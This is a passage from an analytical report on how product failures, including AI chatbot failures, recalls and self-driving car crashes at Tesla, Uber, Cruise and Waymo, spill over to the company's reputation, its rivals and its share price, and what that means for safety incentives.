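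Social responsibility covers a lot besides safety, including charity and environmental policy. When a chatbot harms a user, the harm contradicts the developer's promise that the chatbot is safe, but not directly its donations to schools. *Brand crises* (Dawar and Lei, 2009) proposes that the damage depends on how relevant a crisis is to the brand and how familiar customers are with the brand. If relevance increases the damage, a developer that sells itself on safety has more to fear from a safety failure than Hang and Chen's results alone suggest.

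A well-regarded deployer may face a similar risk from its supplier. Singh and colleagues (2019) studied alliances in which only one of the partner brands caused a crisis. The other partner's high standing softened the effect of an accident, but if the crisis was preventable, that partner suffered from its association with the brand at fault. A respected bank that offers a chatbot built on another company's model therefore has good reason to ask how that company tests the model.

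The larger loss could make a developer with a reputation for safety more careful. The value of that reputation depends on how safe the developer really is. In an invented example, a serious failure costs an ordinary developer 100 and one known for safety 150. If the ordinary developer has a 20% chance of a serious failure, its expected loss is 20. A developer that advertises safety but is no safer has an expected loss of 30, while one that cuts the chance to 10% has an expected loss of 15. Ignoring testing costs and any extra sales, a developer known for safety breaks even with the ordinary one at a chance of about 13%. The larger loss therefore discourages empty claims about safety more than true ones.

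That reasoning only covers failures that become known. The developer's promises also matter. A serious failure contradicts the claim that a chatbot is safe, but not necessarily a published account of which dangers the developer tested for and what it found. The experiments on effort and expectations suggest that the second kind of claim would hold up better after a failure, though none of them compared the two.

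## Sales and share prices after product failures

The best studies of sales after a product failure are about cars and toys. Researchers studying AI have relied mainly on share prices, which they usually analyse with event studies.

### How an event study works

An event study compares a company's share price after some news with an estimate of what the price would have been without the news. Suppose a developer's shares usually rise or fall by 1.2% when the stock market rises or falls by 1%. On the day its chatbot fails, the market rises by 1% and the developer's shares fall by 2.8%. Without the failure, the shares would probably have risen by 1.2%, so the abnormal return, which is the difference between the actual and expected returns, is −4%. If the company was worth $50 billion before the failure, the failure seems to have cost its shareholders $2 billion.

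Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors can take time to react. But shares also move for other reasons. If this developer's shares typically differ from the prediction by 2% on an ordinary day, they will differ by about 3.5% over three days, so a three-day loss of 4% could easily be chance. Most studies pool many events because averaging reduces this error. Over 100 unrelated failures, the typical error would fall to about 0.35%.

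An abnormal return reflects all the costs that investors expect from a failure, including refunds, lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales of all the company's products. It includes any spillover within the company but cannot separate it from the other costs. In their study of British penalties, Armour and colleagues could at least subtract the fines, but few AI failures have published costs that could be subtracted in the same way.

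Spillover to rivals can distort estimates of how much a product failure lowered a company's share price. Event studies often predict a company's return from an index of its industry. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) point out in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that the same news may move the index. When Intel disclosed delays to its new chips in July 2020, its shares fell and those of its competitor AMD rose. An index that included AMD would have made Intel's loss look larger than it was.

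Harmful spillover instead makes the developer's loss look too small. In the invented example, suppose a researcher uses an index of AI companies that would have risen by 1% but falls by 1% because the failure also hurts rivals. The developer's predicted return is then −1.2%, so its abnormal return is −1.6% instead of −4%. The researcher would miss more than half of the developer's loss and all of its rivals' losses.

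### The company's other products

In 1986 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on the Audi 5000's alleged sudden acceleration. Audi's annual US sales fell 83%, from 74,061 cars in 1985 to 12,283 in 1991, according to Ries' *Audi's Visual Hammer. An opportunity missed* (2012). These totals do not show how much of the loss came from other Audi models, or how many buyers the company would have lost anyway.

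Sullivan (1990), in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, developed a method for measuring how news about one product changes demand for others with the same name. The Audi 5000's problems reduced demand for other Audis, and Jaguar's first major model change in 17 years increased demand for its other cars. The study measures spillover within a company and does not cover rivals.

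American regulators eventually concluded that most of the Audi drivers had probably pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. Adweek reported that every government investigation cleared the company, but its image never fully recovered. A more reliable throttle would not have prevented this loss, so such losses give companies little incentive to engineer carefully. They might still encourage a design that makes the pedals harder to confuse. AI developers could face similar losses when users misunderstand what a product does.

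The record for the toy industry is much more detailed. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced more than 200 recalls of toys and other children's products, most of them because of lead. Almost all of the recalled toys were made in China. In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) studied toy sales after the recalls. Most of the recalled toys were already off the market, and shops had to stop selling the rest, so any fall in sales was spillover to other toys.

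In the 2009 working paper, Freedman and colleagues used monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. When a manufacturer had recalled one type of toy, its Christmas sales of that type were about 30% lower. Its other types of toy suffered no extra loss and even did better than those of manufacturers that had recalled nothing. The table shows what happened after Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures and playsets.

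| Toys | Estimated change in Christmas sales |
|---|---|
| Mattel's Dora figures and playsets | −53% |
| Mattel's other figures and playsets | −38% |
| Mattel's Dora toys of other types | slight rise |
| Mattel's remaining toys | −12% |
| Rivals' Dora toys of other types | more than +40% |

Parents avoided the type of toy that Mattel had recalled but not other Dora toys, and many apparently bought one of those instead. After RC2 recalled Thomas the Tank Engine trains, however, sales of other companies' Thomas toys fell at about twice the rate of those companies' remaining toys. Freedman and colleagues suggest that similarity explains the difference. Nearly all Thomas toys are trains or train accessories, while Dora's name appears on products as varied as umbrellas and toy kitchens. By that reasoning, a chatbot's failure would be more likely to hurt sales of a voice assistant if both ran on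 the same model.

Parents may also not have known which company made which toys. For example, someone avoiding Mattel might have bought a Fisher-Price toy without knowing that Mattel owns Fisher-Price. Freedman and colleagues could not distinguish this confusion from a reasonable judgement that different types of toy carry different risks.

The spillover is easier to see among carmakers, which usually sell all their models under one name. Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, followed online talk about 48 models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler during a series of recalls. They used software to measure how negative the talk was each day, then tested whether a rise in complaints about one model tended to precede a rise in complaints about another. According to the University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms'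 rivals, too* (2015), a recall of the Toyota Corolla also raised worries about the Tacoma, a pickup truck, and the Prius, a hybrid.

The results for cars support the first hypothesis, that a failure costs a company more because it damages the company's other products. The results for toys are evidence against it for large companies with many brands. Freedman and colleagues conclude that such a company may be able to replace lost sales of one type of toy with sales of another, so the prospect of a recall gives it a weaker reason to invest in safety. It also has a reason to publicise a recall under the brand's name and keep its own name out of the news.

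### Innocent rivals

Manufacturers that had no recalls in 2007 also saw their Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys fall, to about 25% below 2005 levels. Freedman and colleagues doubt that the economy caused the drop, because video game sales rose by about 43% between 2006 and 2007 and book sales held steady. But they had no comparison group of similar toys that the recalls could not have affected, so some other change in demand may account for part of the drop.

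Some suspicion of the innocent manufacturers was reasonable, because almost the whole industry produced in China and the recalls suggested a problem with that practice as much as with any one company. In a poll of 2,565 American adults that October, 45% said they would avoid toys from China. Toy imports from China still exceeded forecasts, perhaps because shoppers could find few infant toys made anywhere else. People who say they will avoid AI may also struggle to find alternatives once most software includes it.

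Mattel's sales are the most worrying result for safety incentives. Mattel had several of the year's most publicised recalls, yet its infant and preschool sales fell by only about 17%, less than those of manufacturers with no recalls. The recalls may still have hurt Mattel, since it might have had a very good year without them, and Freedman and colleagues suspect that large manufacturers spent money on rebuilding their reputations. But a smaller company that had tested its toys properly would have seen little reward for it that Christmas.

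The Volkswagen scandal is a clearer case of overgeneralisation, because one company had deliberately cheated. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had used software to make its diesel cars pass emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, compared sales of other German makes with those of other cars before and after the scandal, and combined this with a model of how buyers choose between cars. The scandal lowered the value American buyers placed on the other German makes by an average of $2,057 per car and reduced those companies' annual sales by an estimated 34.6%.

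In an earlier version of their paper, Bachmann and colleagues separated three effects of the Volkswagen scandal on sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. Damage to these brands' reputations accounted for most of the loss. Some buyers also turned away from diesel cars, which added to the loss, while some former Volkswagen customers bought another German car, which reduced it. The combined net loss was about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. The two versions of the paper express the damage differently, and both depend on assumptions about what buyers would have done without the scandal, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

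Spillover in Borah and Tellis's study also depended on nationality. Complaints about Toyota spread to Honda and Nissan, which are also Japanese, while a Toyota recall reduced complaints about Chrysler and raised Chrysler's sales and share price for a time. Spillover was stronger from a leading car model to a less popular one than the reverse, which fits Roehm and Tybout's finding about typical brands better than it fits the restaurant experiment. If buyers also group AI developers by nationality, a failure at an American developer would hurt its American rivals and help Chinese ones.

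The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret. Borah and Tellis estimate that online talk made a recall's effect on later sales about 4.5 times as large. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* reports that a 1% rise in concerns about a rival model cost a car model $3.8 million in monthly sales. Yet the talk set off by a rival's recall reduced an innocent company's market value by only $7.3 million on average over six days, a trivial sum for a large carmaker. The method also infers influence from timing, but a news story about car safety in general could cause complaints about Toyota one day and Honda the next without either causing the other.

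Companies sometimes try to win customers after a rival's product fails, even when their own products have the same fault. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) report that after a Toyota recall, General Motors offered car buyers incentives and promised them peace of mind. Some of the brands it advertised used the same accelerator pedal as Toyota. Deployers that build on the same AI model could do the same to one another, and customers would find it even harder to notice that the products share a component.

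### When a rival's misconduct devalues good conduct

A safety incentive depends partly on how much a good reputation is worth, and rivals can reduce its value. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Akbar, Ho and Truong (2025) studied 1,947 American companies between 2007 and 2019, excluding any that had an environmental or social scandal of their own. They tested whether a scandal at one of a company's five closest competitors changed how much investors would pay for the company's own record of responsible conduct.

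The study measured a company's value by Tobin's q, which is roughly its market value divided by the value of its assets. It measured conduct by a rating that covers the environment, employees, community, diversity, human rights and products. After a competitor's scandal, each additional point on this rating was associated with a q 0.153 lower than it would otherwise have been. Companies at the 90th percentile of the rating scored 0.474 points more than those at the 10th, so they lost an extra 3.2% or so of their value, based on the average q of 2.278 (0.474 × 0.153 ÷ 2.278).

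That is large compared with what good conduct was worth. In a simpler version of the analysis, the same difference in ratings was associated with a value about 3.5% higher on average. The two estimates come from different statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one competitor's scandal could cancel most of the benefit. The effect faded after two years.

Companies rated highly for responsibility lost more sales growth and profit than others after a competitor's scandal, and investors demanded a higher return for holding their shares. Akbar and colleagues think the scandal made people doubt whether responsible companies meant what they said. The loss was greater when the company in the scandal had also been highly rated, which supports this explanation. It was also greater in very competitive industries and where products were standardised, since companies are harder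 to tell apart under those conditions.

Hang and Chen found that a well-regarded company loses more reputation from its own misconduct, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. Akbar and colleagues found that such a company also loses more from misconduct it could not have prevented, which weakens the incentive to build a good reputation. The second effect could matter more when a developer with several careless rivals is deciding whether to pay for another year of testing. That developer would also have more reason to support rules that bind those rivals.

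The evidence is only moderately strong. The main result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a check meant to rule out industry-wide shocks gave a weaker result. The rating also covers much more than safety. A competitor's scandal may reduce the value of a chemical company's diversity record for reasons that would not apply to a developer's published safety tests, which outsiders can examine.

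### Losses that event studies miss or exaggerate

The toy recalls also show how an event study can miss a real loss. Freedman and colleagues followed 18 publicly traded toy manufacturers. Between 22 May and the end of 2007, share prices fell by 25.6% for manufacturers with recalls that year and by 7.6% for those without, while the wider market showed no similar change. So investors, unlike shoppers, seemed to distinguish between the two groups, though both were small.

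In the event study, the average abnormal return over the three days around each 2007 recall was −0.37%, which was not statistically significant. RC2's shares fell by 9.1% on the day of one recall but seemed to recover much of the loss within days. Investors had apparently lowered their opinion of the industry gradually, which the study would have missed because an event study detects only sudden changes.

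The recalls were also too close together for Freedman and colleagues to tell which recall had hurt which company. Of the 25 recalls in their sample, 23 had another recall within the surrounding 21-day window. Rivals' shares fell significantly after one of Mattel's recalls, but RC2, one of those rivals, announced disappointing earnings on the same day. AI failures are now frequent enough that their effects are similarly hard to separate.

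Research on cyberattacks illustrates the risk of reporting a loss with too much confidence. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined 167 incidents at North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by an average of 0.74% or 0.89% over three days, depending on the benchmark. This was close to earlier findings, and the result was at least weakly significant by the usual calculation.

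The usual calculation probably overstates how reliable the average is. It assumes that the incidents are unrelated, but many of the victims were technology companies, whose shares tend to move together, and an attack on one may alarm investors in others. It also assumes that shares vary no more on the day of an attack than on any other day, but some companies' shares react strongly to an attack while others barely move.

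The correction for related movements multiplies the margin of error by

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their unexplained price movements. In a subset of 48 companies, r was only 0.012, but that was enough to widen the margin by about 25%. One measure of the average loss in this subset was 2.58 times its standard error, comfortably above the conventional threshold of about 2. Correcting for related movements reduced the ratio to 2.10, and correcting for the extra variation around attacks as well reduced it to 1.23. After both corrections, none of the average losses in the study was significant.

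The corrections don't change the estimated loss, so cyberattacks may still reduce share prices by nearly 1%, but the evidence for this is weaker than researchers had believed. The loss after data breaches did look significant, averaging about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. But Celeny and colleagues tested ten types of incident, and one of ten can easily look significant by chance.

### Share prices after AI failures

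*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the largest event study of AI failures, covers 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and small companies lost proportionally more than large ones. Later failures did more damage than earlier ones, perhaps because companies depended more on AI by then or journalists paid more attention to it.

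Investors reacted most strongly to inaccurate AI, then to unsafe AI, then to privacy breaches, and least to unfair treatment. This ranking partly resembles Armour and colleagues' finding about harm to outsiders, since someone a hiring algorithm unfairly rejects was never the company's customer.

Song and colleagues measured the loss to the company whose service failed, but they did not measure how much rivals lost or gained. Their sample is also smaller than the one in which Celeny and colleagues found that the effect was no longer statistically significant, and it may have the same weaknesses, since early adopters of AI probably have much in common.

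Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) looked for spillover to an industry in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* They analysed AI incidents at five American banks and financial companies and found an average short-term loss of 21.04% at these firms and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry.

Five companies are too few to support either figure. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would average 21%, so a single bank in serious trouble could account for most of the average. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others. The incidents may have contributed to these problems, but badly run banks may also be more likely to have both AI incidents and falling share prices. An average loss more than 20 times that from a cyberattack needs some explanation of this kind.

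The industry's loss is small enough to be chance. If the daily returns of financial shares typically differ from predictions by 0.5%, the average over five three-day periods will typically be off by about 0.4%, three times the reported loss. Even an exact figure would combine the harm from spillover with competitors' gains, so neither could be measured separately.

### Losses along the supply chain

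A developer's failure can also hurt the deployers that buy from it. Using an event study and a technique for finding combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms* that AI ethics failures have negative effects on customer firms. Tsoy's model omits this effect, since a deployer in it loses reputation only from its own accidents. A deployer that also expects to suffer from its supplier's scandals has a further reason to pay more for a developer with a good record.

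A recall can also hurt the manufacturer's suppliers. *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 recalls of at least a million vehicles each and the share prices of the carmakers' parts suppliers. The suppliers' shares fell by an average of 0.40%. Suppliers lost more if they earned more of their revenue from the carmaker, and less if they had voluntarily published information about their customers.

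Tsoy's main model assumes that a developer loses nothing directly when a deployer's chatbot fails. Pupovac and colleagues' results on car recalls suggest that it would lose something, at least if the deployer was an important customer. But the suppliers' losses in that study probably had little to do with reputation, because the sample left out recalls that regulators or journalists had blamed on a supplier's parts. Investors were mostly worried that the carmaker would order less. The study's 896 pairs of carmakers and suppliers come from only 27 recalls, so they are weaker evidence than 896 independent cases would be.

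### How investors price the risks of generative AI

Investors may also react to the risk of AI failures before any occur. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines share prices after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It excludes technology companies to focus on companies that use AI rather than develop it, and compares them by their ESG ratings, which score how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks.

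Over about two weeks, companies in the lowest-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, while the highest-rated fifth gained about 1%. The gap was wider among companies with more exposure to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially scores for privacy and data security. The price of insurance against a very large fall in the share price also rose more for companies that managed social risks badly. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between the two groups, so Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding compensation for the risk of a rare disaster.

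Their model explains why most of the penalty should fall on the worst companies. The chance of a serious incident is

p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

where z is how much the company uses AI and s is how well it manages social risk, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant p₀ is the risk without any AI, and η determines how much AI can add. A company that improves s from 0 to 0.5 removes three-quarters of the risk that AI adds, and going from 0.5 to 1 removes only the remaining quarter.

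Share prices fitted this pattern. Companies in the lowest fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than those in the middle, but there was little difference between the middle and the top. If investors in AI developers behave the same way, a careless developer would improve its share price by becoming average, but would have little more to gain in the stock market from becoming excellent.

The study's main weakness is that every company experienced the same event in the same two weeks. Anything else that hurt badly rated companies in December 2022 could have produced a similar gap, but only if it hurt those with high AI exposure most. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore repeated the test for November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, amid reports of disagreement about safety. Badly rated companies with high AI exposure again did worse than well-rated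 ones.

Ceccarelli and Wang found that an investor who bought badly rated companies with high AI exposure, and bet against well-rated ones, would have gained about 55% in 2023 and 2024. They see this as the reward for bearing the risk of AI disasters. It could also mean that investors had overreacted to ChatGPT's release and later corrected themselves. In that case, the penalty for poor risk management was a temporary mistake, and companies that ignored it suffered no lasting loss.

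### Developers without traded shares

Event studies are of little use for the developers that matter most here, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares when most of the well-known AI failures happened. Private investors value these companies, but usually months apart, and in that time new models and customers change the value far more than any one failure does.

Google, Microsoft and Meta were publicly traded, but AI products were only part of what they sold. If a chatbot accounts for 5% of a company's value and a failure destroys a fifth of that, the shares should fall by 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. When shares fall much further on the day of a chatbot's mistake, investors are probably reassessing the company's whole future in AI.

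Researchers can still study how news from a private developer affects listed companies. Johannesson and colleagues describe how shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in February 2026 after Anthropic released a tool for legal work. That case involved competition rather than a product failure, but the same approach could show whether investors in Google expect it to gain or lose when ChatGPT fails. Share prices would show only the net effect of lost trust and competitive gain. Sales records that track individual customers as they switch chatbots could separate the two effects. Bachmann and colleagues used a model to try to separate them for car buyers.

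## Self-driving car crashes and public trust

Self-driving cars have a longer history of serious public failures than chatbots, and pollsters questioned people soon after several of them. Two close rivals, Cruise and Waymo, both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Cruise closed after a crash, while Waymo grew.

### Tesla in 2016

Joshua Brown died on 7 May 2016 when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. News of the crash came out on 30 June, between two surveys by the consulting firm AlixPartners. Lienert reported in *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* that Americans' interest in self-driving fell by about 3 percentage points between the surveys, while awareness of the technology rose by about 10 points, to more than 80%.

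The fall in interest could easily be due to chance. The July survey had just over 1,500 respondents. If the earlier one was about the same size, sampling error alone could produce a change of up to 3.6 points. Many people apparently first heard of self-driving cars in the weeks when the main news about them was a death, yet interest hardly changed.

Respondents also still trusted Silicon Valley companies such as Tesla more than traditional carmakers to supply the technology. The Boston Consulting Group ran its own survey that July and found little change in opinion since the previous year. Willingness to try a fully self-driving car had fallen slightly, to 48% in the United States and 41% in Germany, but had risen from 75% to 81% in China.

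Tesla continued its programme after the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, investigated and identified no defect in Autopilot, as Morris notes in *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech*. In September 2016 Tesla released an update that locked drivers out of Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored its warnings. A month later it began fitting all its new cars with the hardware it said full self-driving would need.

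### Uber in 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber halted its tests there and in Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, but two years later agreed to sell its self-driving division to another developer, Aurora. Uber's ride-hailing business kept growing in 2018, so any reputational spillover from the crash to that business was too small to stop its growth. Customers had little reason to connect the test cars with the ride-hailing service, since a person drove every car they ordered.

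The motoring organisation AAA polled American drivers three months before the death and again a few weeks after it. The share who would be "too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle" rose from 63% to 73%, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) reports a rise from 49% to 64% among millennials. With about 1,000 people in each poll, a change of more than 4 points is unlikely to be chance.

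The Tempe death may not explain the whole increase. Walter Huang died a few days later when his Tesla hit a highway barrier with Autopilot engaged, and AAA conducted its April poll after both crashes. AAA also didn't name a company in its question, so the answers show a loss of trust in the technology but not whether people distinguished Uber from its rivals.

In March and April 2018, after both deaths, the car-shopping site Autolist asked 1,326 consumers which company they trusted most to bring a self-driving car to market. Morris reports that 32% chose Tesla, 15% Toyota, 6% Uber and less than 1% Waymo, while 27% trusted no company to build one.

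Tesla's first place is weak evidence that its own crash did it no harm. There is no earlier figure to compare with Autolist's result, and a company can lose many supporters and still lead. If 45% had chosen Tesla before the crash, a drop to 32% would be a serious loss. Morris, whose article first appeared on the website of a company that sells Tesla accessories, concluded that car buyers might be slow to jump to conclusions. He also acknowledged that Tesla might have come first because it was the most familiar name.

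The implication for safety incentives is clearer in Waymo's case. A good safety record can bring in customers only if they have heard of the company. Waymo's cars had killed nobody, but this won it almost no trust. Few respondents seem to have recognised the name, and the survey did not mention that Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### Cruise in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The taxi ran over her and dragged her 20 feet. According to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust*, California officials later claimed that Cruise had not fully disclosed its video of the collision, and Cruise replied that it had shared the full video.

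California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise withdrew its entire US fleet of 950 cars. Both co-founders resigned. In 2024 Cruise admitted sending federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December and moved its engineers to driver assistance.

The fine was trivial compared with what Cruise lost when California suspended its permits. A human driver had caused the initial impact, so Cruise might have kept the regulators' confidence if it had promptly reported everything. The case therefore gives other companies a strong reason to be honest with regulators after a crash, but a less certain reason to prevent crashes, since nobody knows how California would have treated Cruise if it had been candid.

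General Motors seems not to have feared much spillover to its ordinary cars. It kept adding its driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, to a wide range of models, even though the system shared a name with Cruise, its robotaxi unit.

AAA's polls show no rise in fear of self-driving cars after the Cruise collision. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Korosec, those for 2021 to 2024 from Teslarati, and the one for 2025 from InsideEVs.

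| AAA poll | US drivers afraid to ride | Notable event since the previous poll listed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Deaths involving an Uber and a Tesla |
| 2021 | 54% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise collision |
| 2025 | 61% | |

AAA published the 2023 poll, which showed the 13-point jump, in March, before the Cruise collision. Automotive Fleet reports that AAA's research director, Greg Brannon, had not expected such a large change but pointed to a number of high-profile crashes. The next poll, the first after the collision, found slightly less fear, though the difference is well within sampling error. Perhaps most people who could be frightened by a crash were already afraid.

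The 10-point rise in fear after the Tempe death is not unusual for this poll. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 polls, and no single event explains either change. Still, a rise within four months, straight after a death, suggests that the crash may have contributed. By 2021 fear had fallen below its level before the death, so any effect the crash had did not last.

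Another AAA survey series shows that drivers' attitudes vary by type of automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on responses from about 2,000 drivers a year. Between 2019 and 2025, trust in driver assistance rose, while trust in fully self-driving cars fell. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis also fell, but comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose.

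Trust in driver assistance has increased even though such systems have been involved in many publicised crashes. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was involved, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Most newer cars have some form of driver assistance, so many people can judge it from their own driving. Few people have ridden in a robotaxi, and most know robotaxis only from the news. This fits the suggestion from the experiments on AI that spillover shrinks as people gain direct experience.

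### Waymo and Tesla robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's best-known recent problem is that its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo had installed a software fix by 17 November 2025 and issued a recall that December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

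The fix was plainly incomplete, but the fact that most incidents came after it does not prove that it failed. Almost a year has passed since the fix, and Waymo has expanded its service in that time. If the cars drove three times as many miles near school buses after the fix as before it, twice as many incidents would mean that the rate had fallen by a third.

Waymo kept growing despite all of this. Gizmodo reports that it operates in 11 cities, and InsideEVs reports that it provides nearly half a million paid rides a week. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026 Americans' impression of the brand worsened, but more of them said they would consider using it. Expansion may explain part of the increase, because people are more likely to consider a taxi service that operates where they live.

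Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a human observer in each. Within days NHTSA was looking into reports that the cars had broken traffic laws, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). By September 2026 Tesla had extended the service to five more cities in Texas and Florida, despite several federal investigations of its driving software. One concerned crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian, and another dozens of cases in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

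Tesla's robotaxis and the cars it sells use closely related software, so spillover between them would be partly justified. In an August 2025 poll, about a third of Americans said Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system despite its name, made them less likely to buy a Tesla (Molla, 2025, *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving*). About half thought it should be illegal. The poll is the most direct sign in these cases that distrust of an AI feature can hurt sales of the product that contains it. But many of those respondents may never have intended to buy a Tesla, and some probably disliked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, for other reasons.

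On 4 September 2026, NHTSA announced an audit of whether Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, complies with safety rules. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal, had launched the day before, and none had crashed. Tesla's shares fell by more than 5% in early trading, according to ABC13 Houston's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). The fall reversed many of the gains from the launch, so it mostly reflected doubt about whether Tesla could sell the new service on schedule.

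### Why Waymo grew after Cruise closed

Cruise and Waymo look like a natural experiment, because they offered similar rides in the same city and only Cruise had a scandal. If the scandal had badly damaged demand for robotaxis in general, Waymo should have struggled. Instead, it kept expanding in San Francisco and Los Angeles and later opened in many other cities. This makes a lasting collapse in demand very unlikely, but demand could still have fallen moderately.

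One reason is that Waymo did not have enough cars for everyone who wanted a ride, and it kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024. Suppose 100,000 people want a ride each week and Waymo can carry only 50,000. If a rival's crash deters a fifth of them, 80,000 still want a ride, so Waymo would still carry 50,000 and only the waiting list would shrink.

Waymo also needs only a small share of the public as riders. As of February 2026, 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). So Waymo can fill its cars while most people remain afraid of them, and *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes roughly that situation in Los Angeles County.

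Polls about fear are therefore a poor guide to sales while the market is small. They become more useful as a company runs out of enthusiasts and has to attract doubters. Some doubters may not be persuaded by any investment in safety. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 survey in which 42% of respondents said they would refuse a robotaxi even if it were completely safe, although some of them may not have believed that it could be.

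Regulation explains much of the difference between the two companies. Cruise's riders had to stop using it because it had no permit to carry them. California let Waymo continue and in March 2024 allowed it to expand. The state blamed only Cruise, and in models of collective reputation, a careful company benefits from its care only if blame falls on the company responsible. But officials examined the evidence before making that distinction, and their decision does not show that customers would have made it too.

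Money also mattered, because robotaxi companies lose large sums for years and need an owner willing to keep funding them. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it gave up, while Alphabet promised Waymo a further $5 billion in July 2024. General Motors might eventually have closed Cruise even without the collision, and Cruise might have survived the collision if its owner had been willing to fund it for longer.

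Waymo also seems to have had the better product. Axios reports that, on the limited figures available in 2023, Waymo had been involved in far fewer incidents than Cruise. Waymo spent five years testing between its first driverless trip in 2015 and its first paid driverless service. Cruise made its first driverless trip in November 2021, and less than two years later its chief executive told investors about plans for up to 14 cities and $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025.

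The best independent evidence on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Companies had to report even minor incidents until a rule change in 2025, so the researchers counted only crashes that a human driver would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. It also had 81% fewer crashes involving injuries.

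In San Francisco, where Waymo competed most directly with Cruise, the reduction in crashes was only 35%. The researchers also counted 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise cars, but Cruise did not provide its mileage, so the study cannot show whether its cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. The study appeared in July 2026, too late to influence anyone who chose Waymo in 2023 or 2024. Riders at the time had to rely on the news, their own journeys and the companies' claims.

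Waymo's expansion also makes it hard to tell from its ridership whether it lost public trust or gained customers from Cruise. Suppose its weekly rides rose by 40,000 after Cruise withdrew. New cars and cities might have added 50,000 rides and former Cruise customers 10,000, while distrust reduced rides by 20,000. Alternatively, new cars and cities might have added all 40,000.

The 2016 crash killed a driver who was supposed to be supervising the car, the 2018 crash killed a pedestrian, and the 2023 crash injured someone and led to a false report. The technology, the regulators and the amount of news coverage also changed between them. With so few events, almost any of these differences could explain why one company recovered and another did not, and more cases would help only if they differed in fewer ways.

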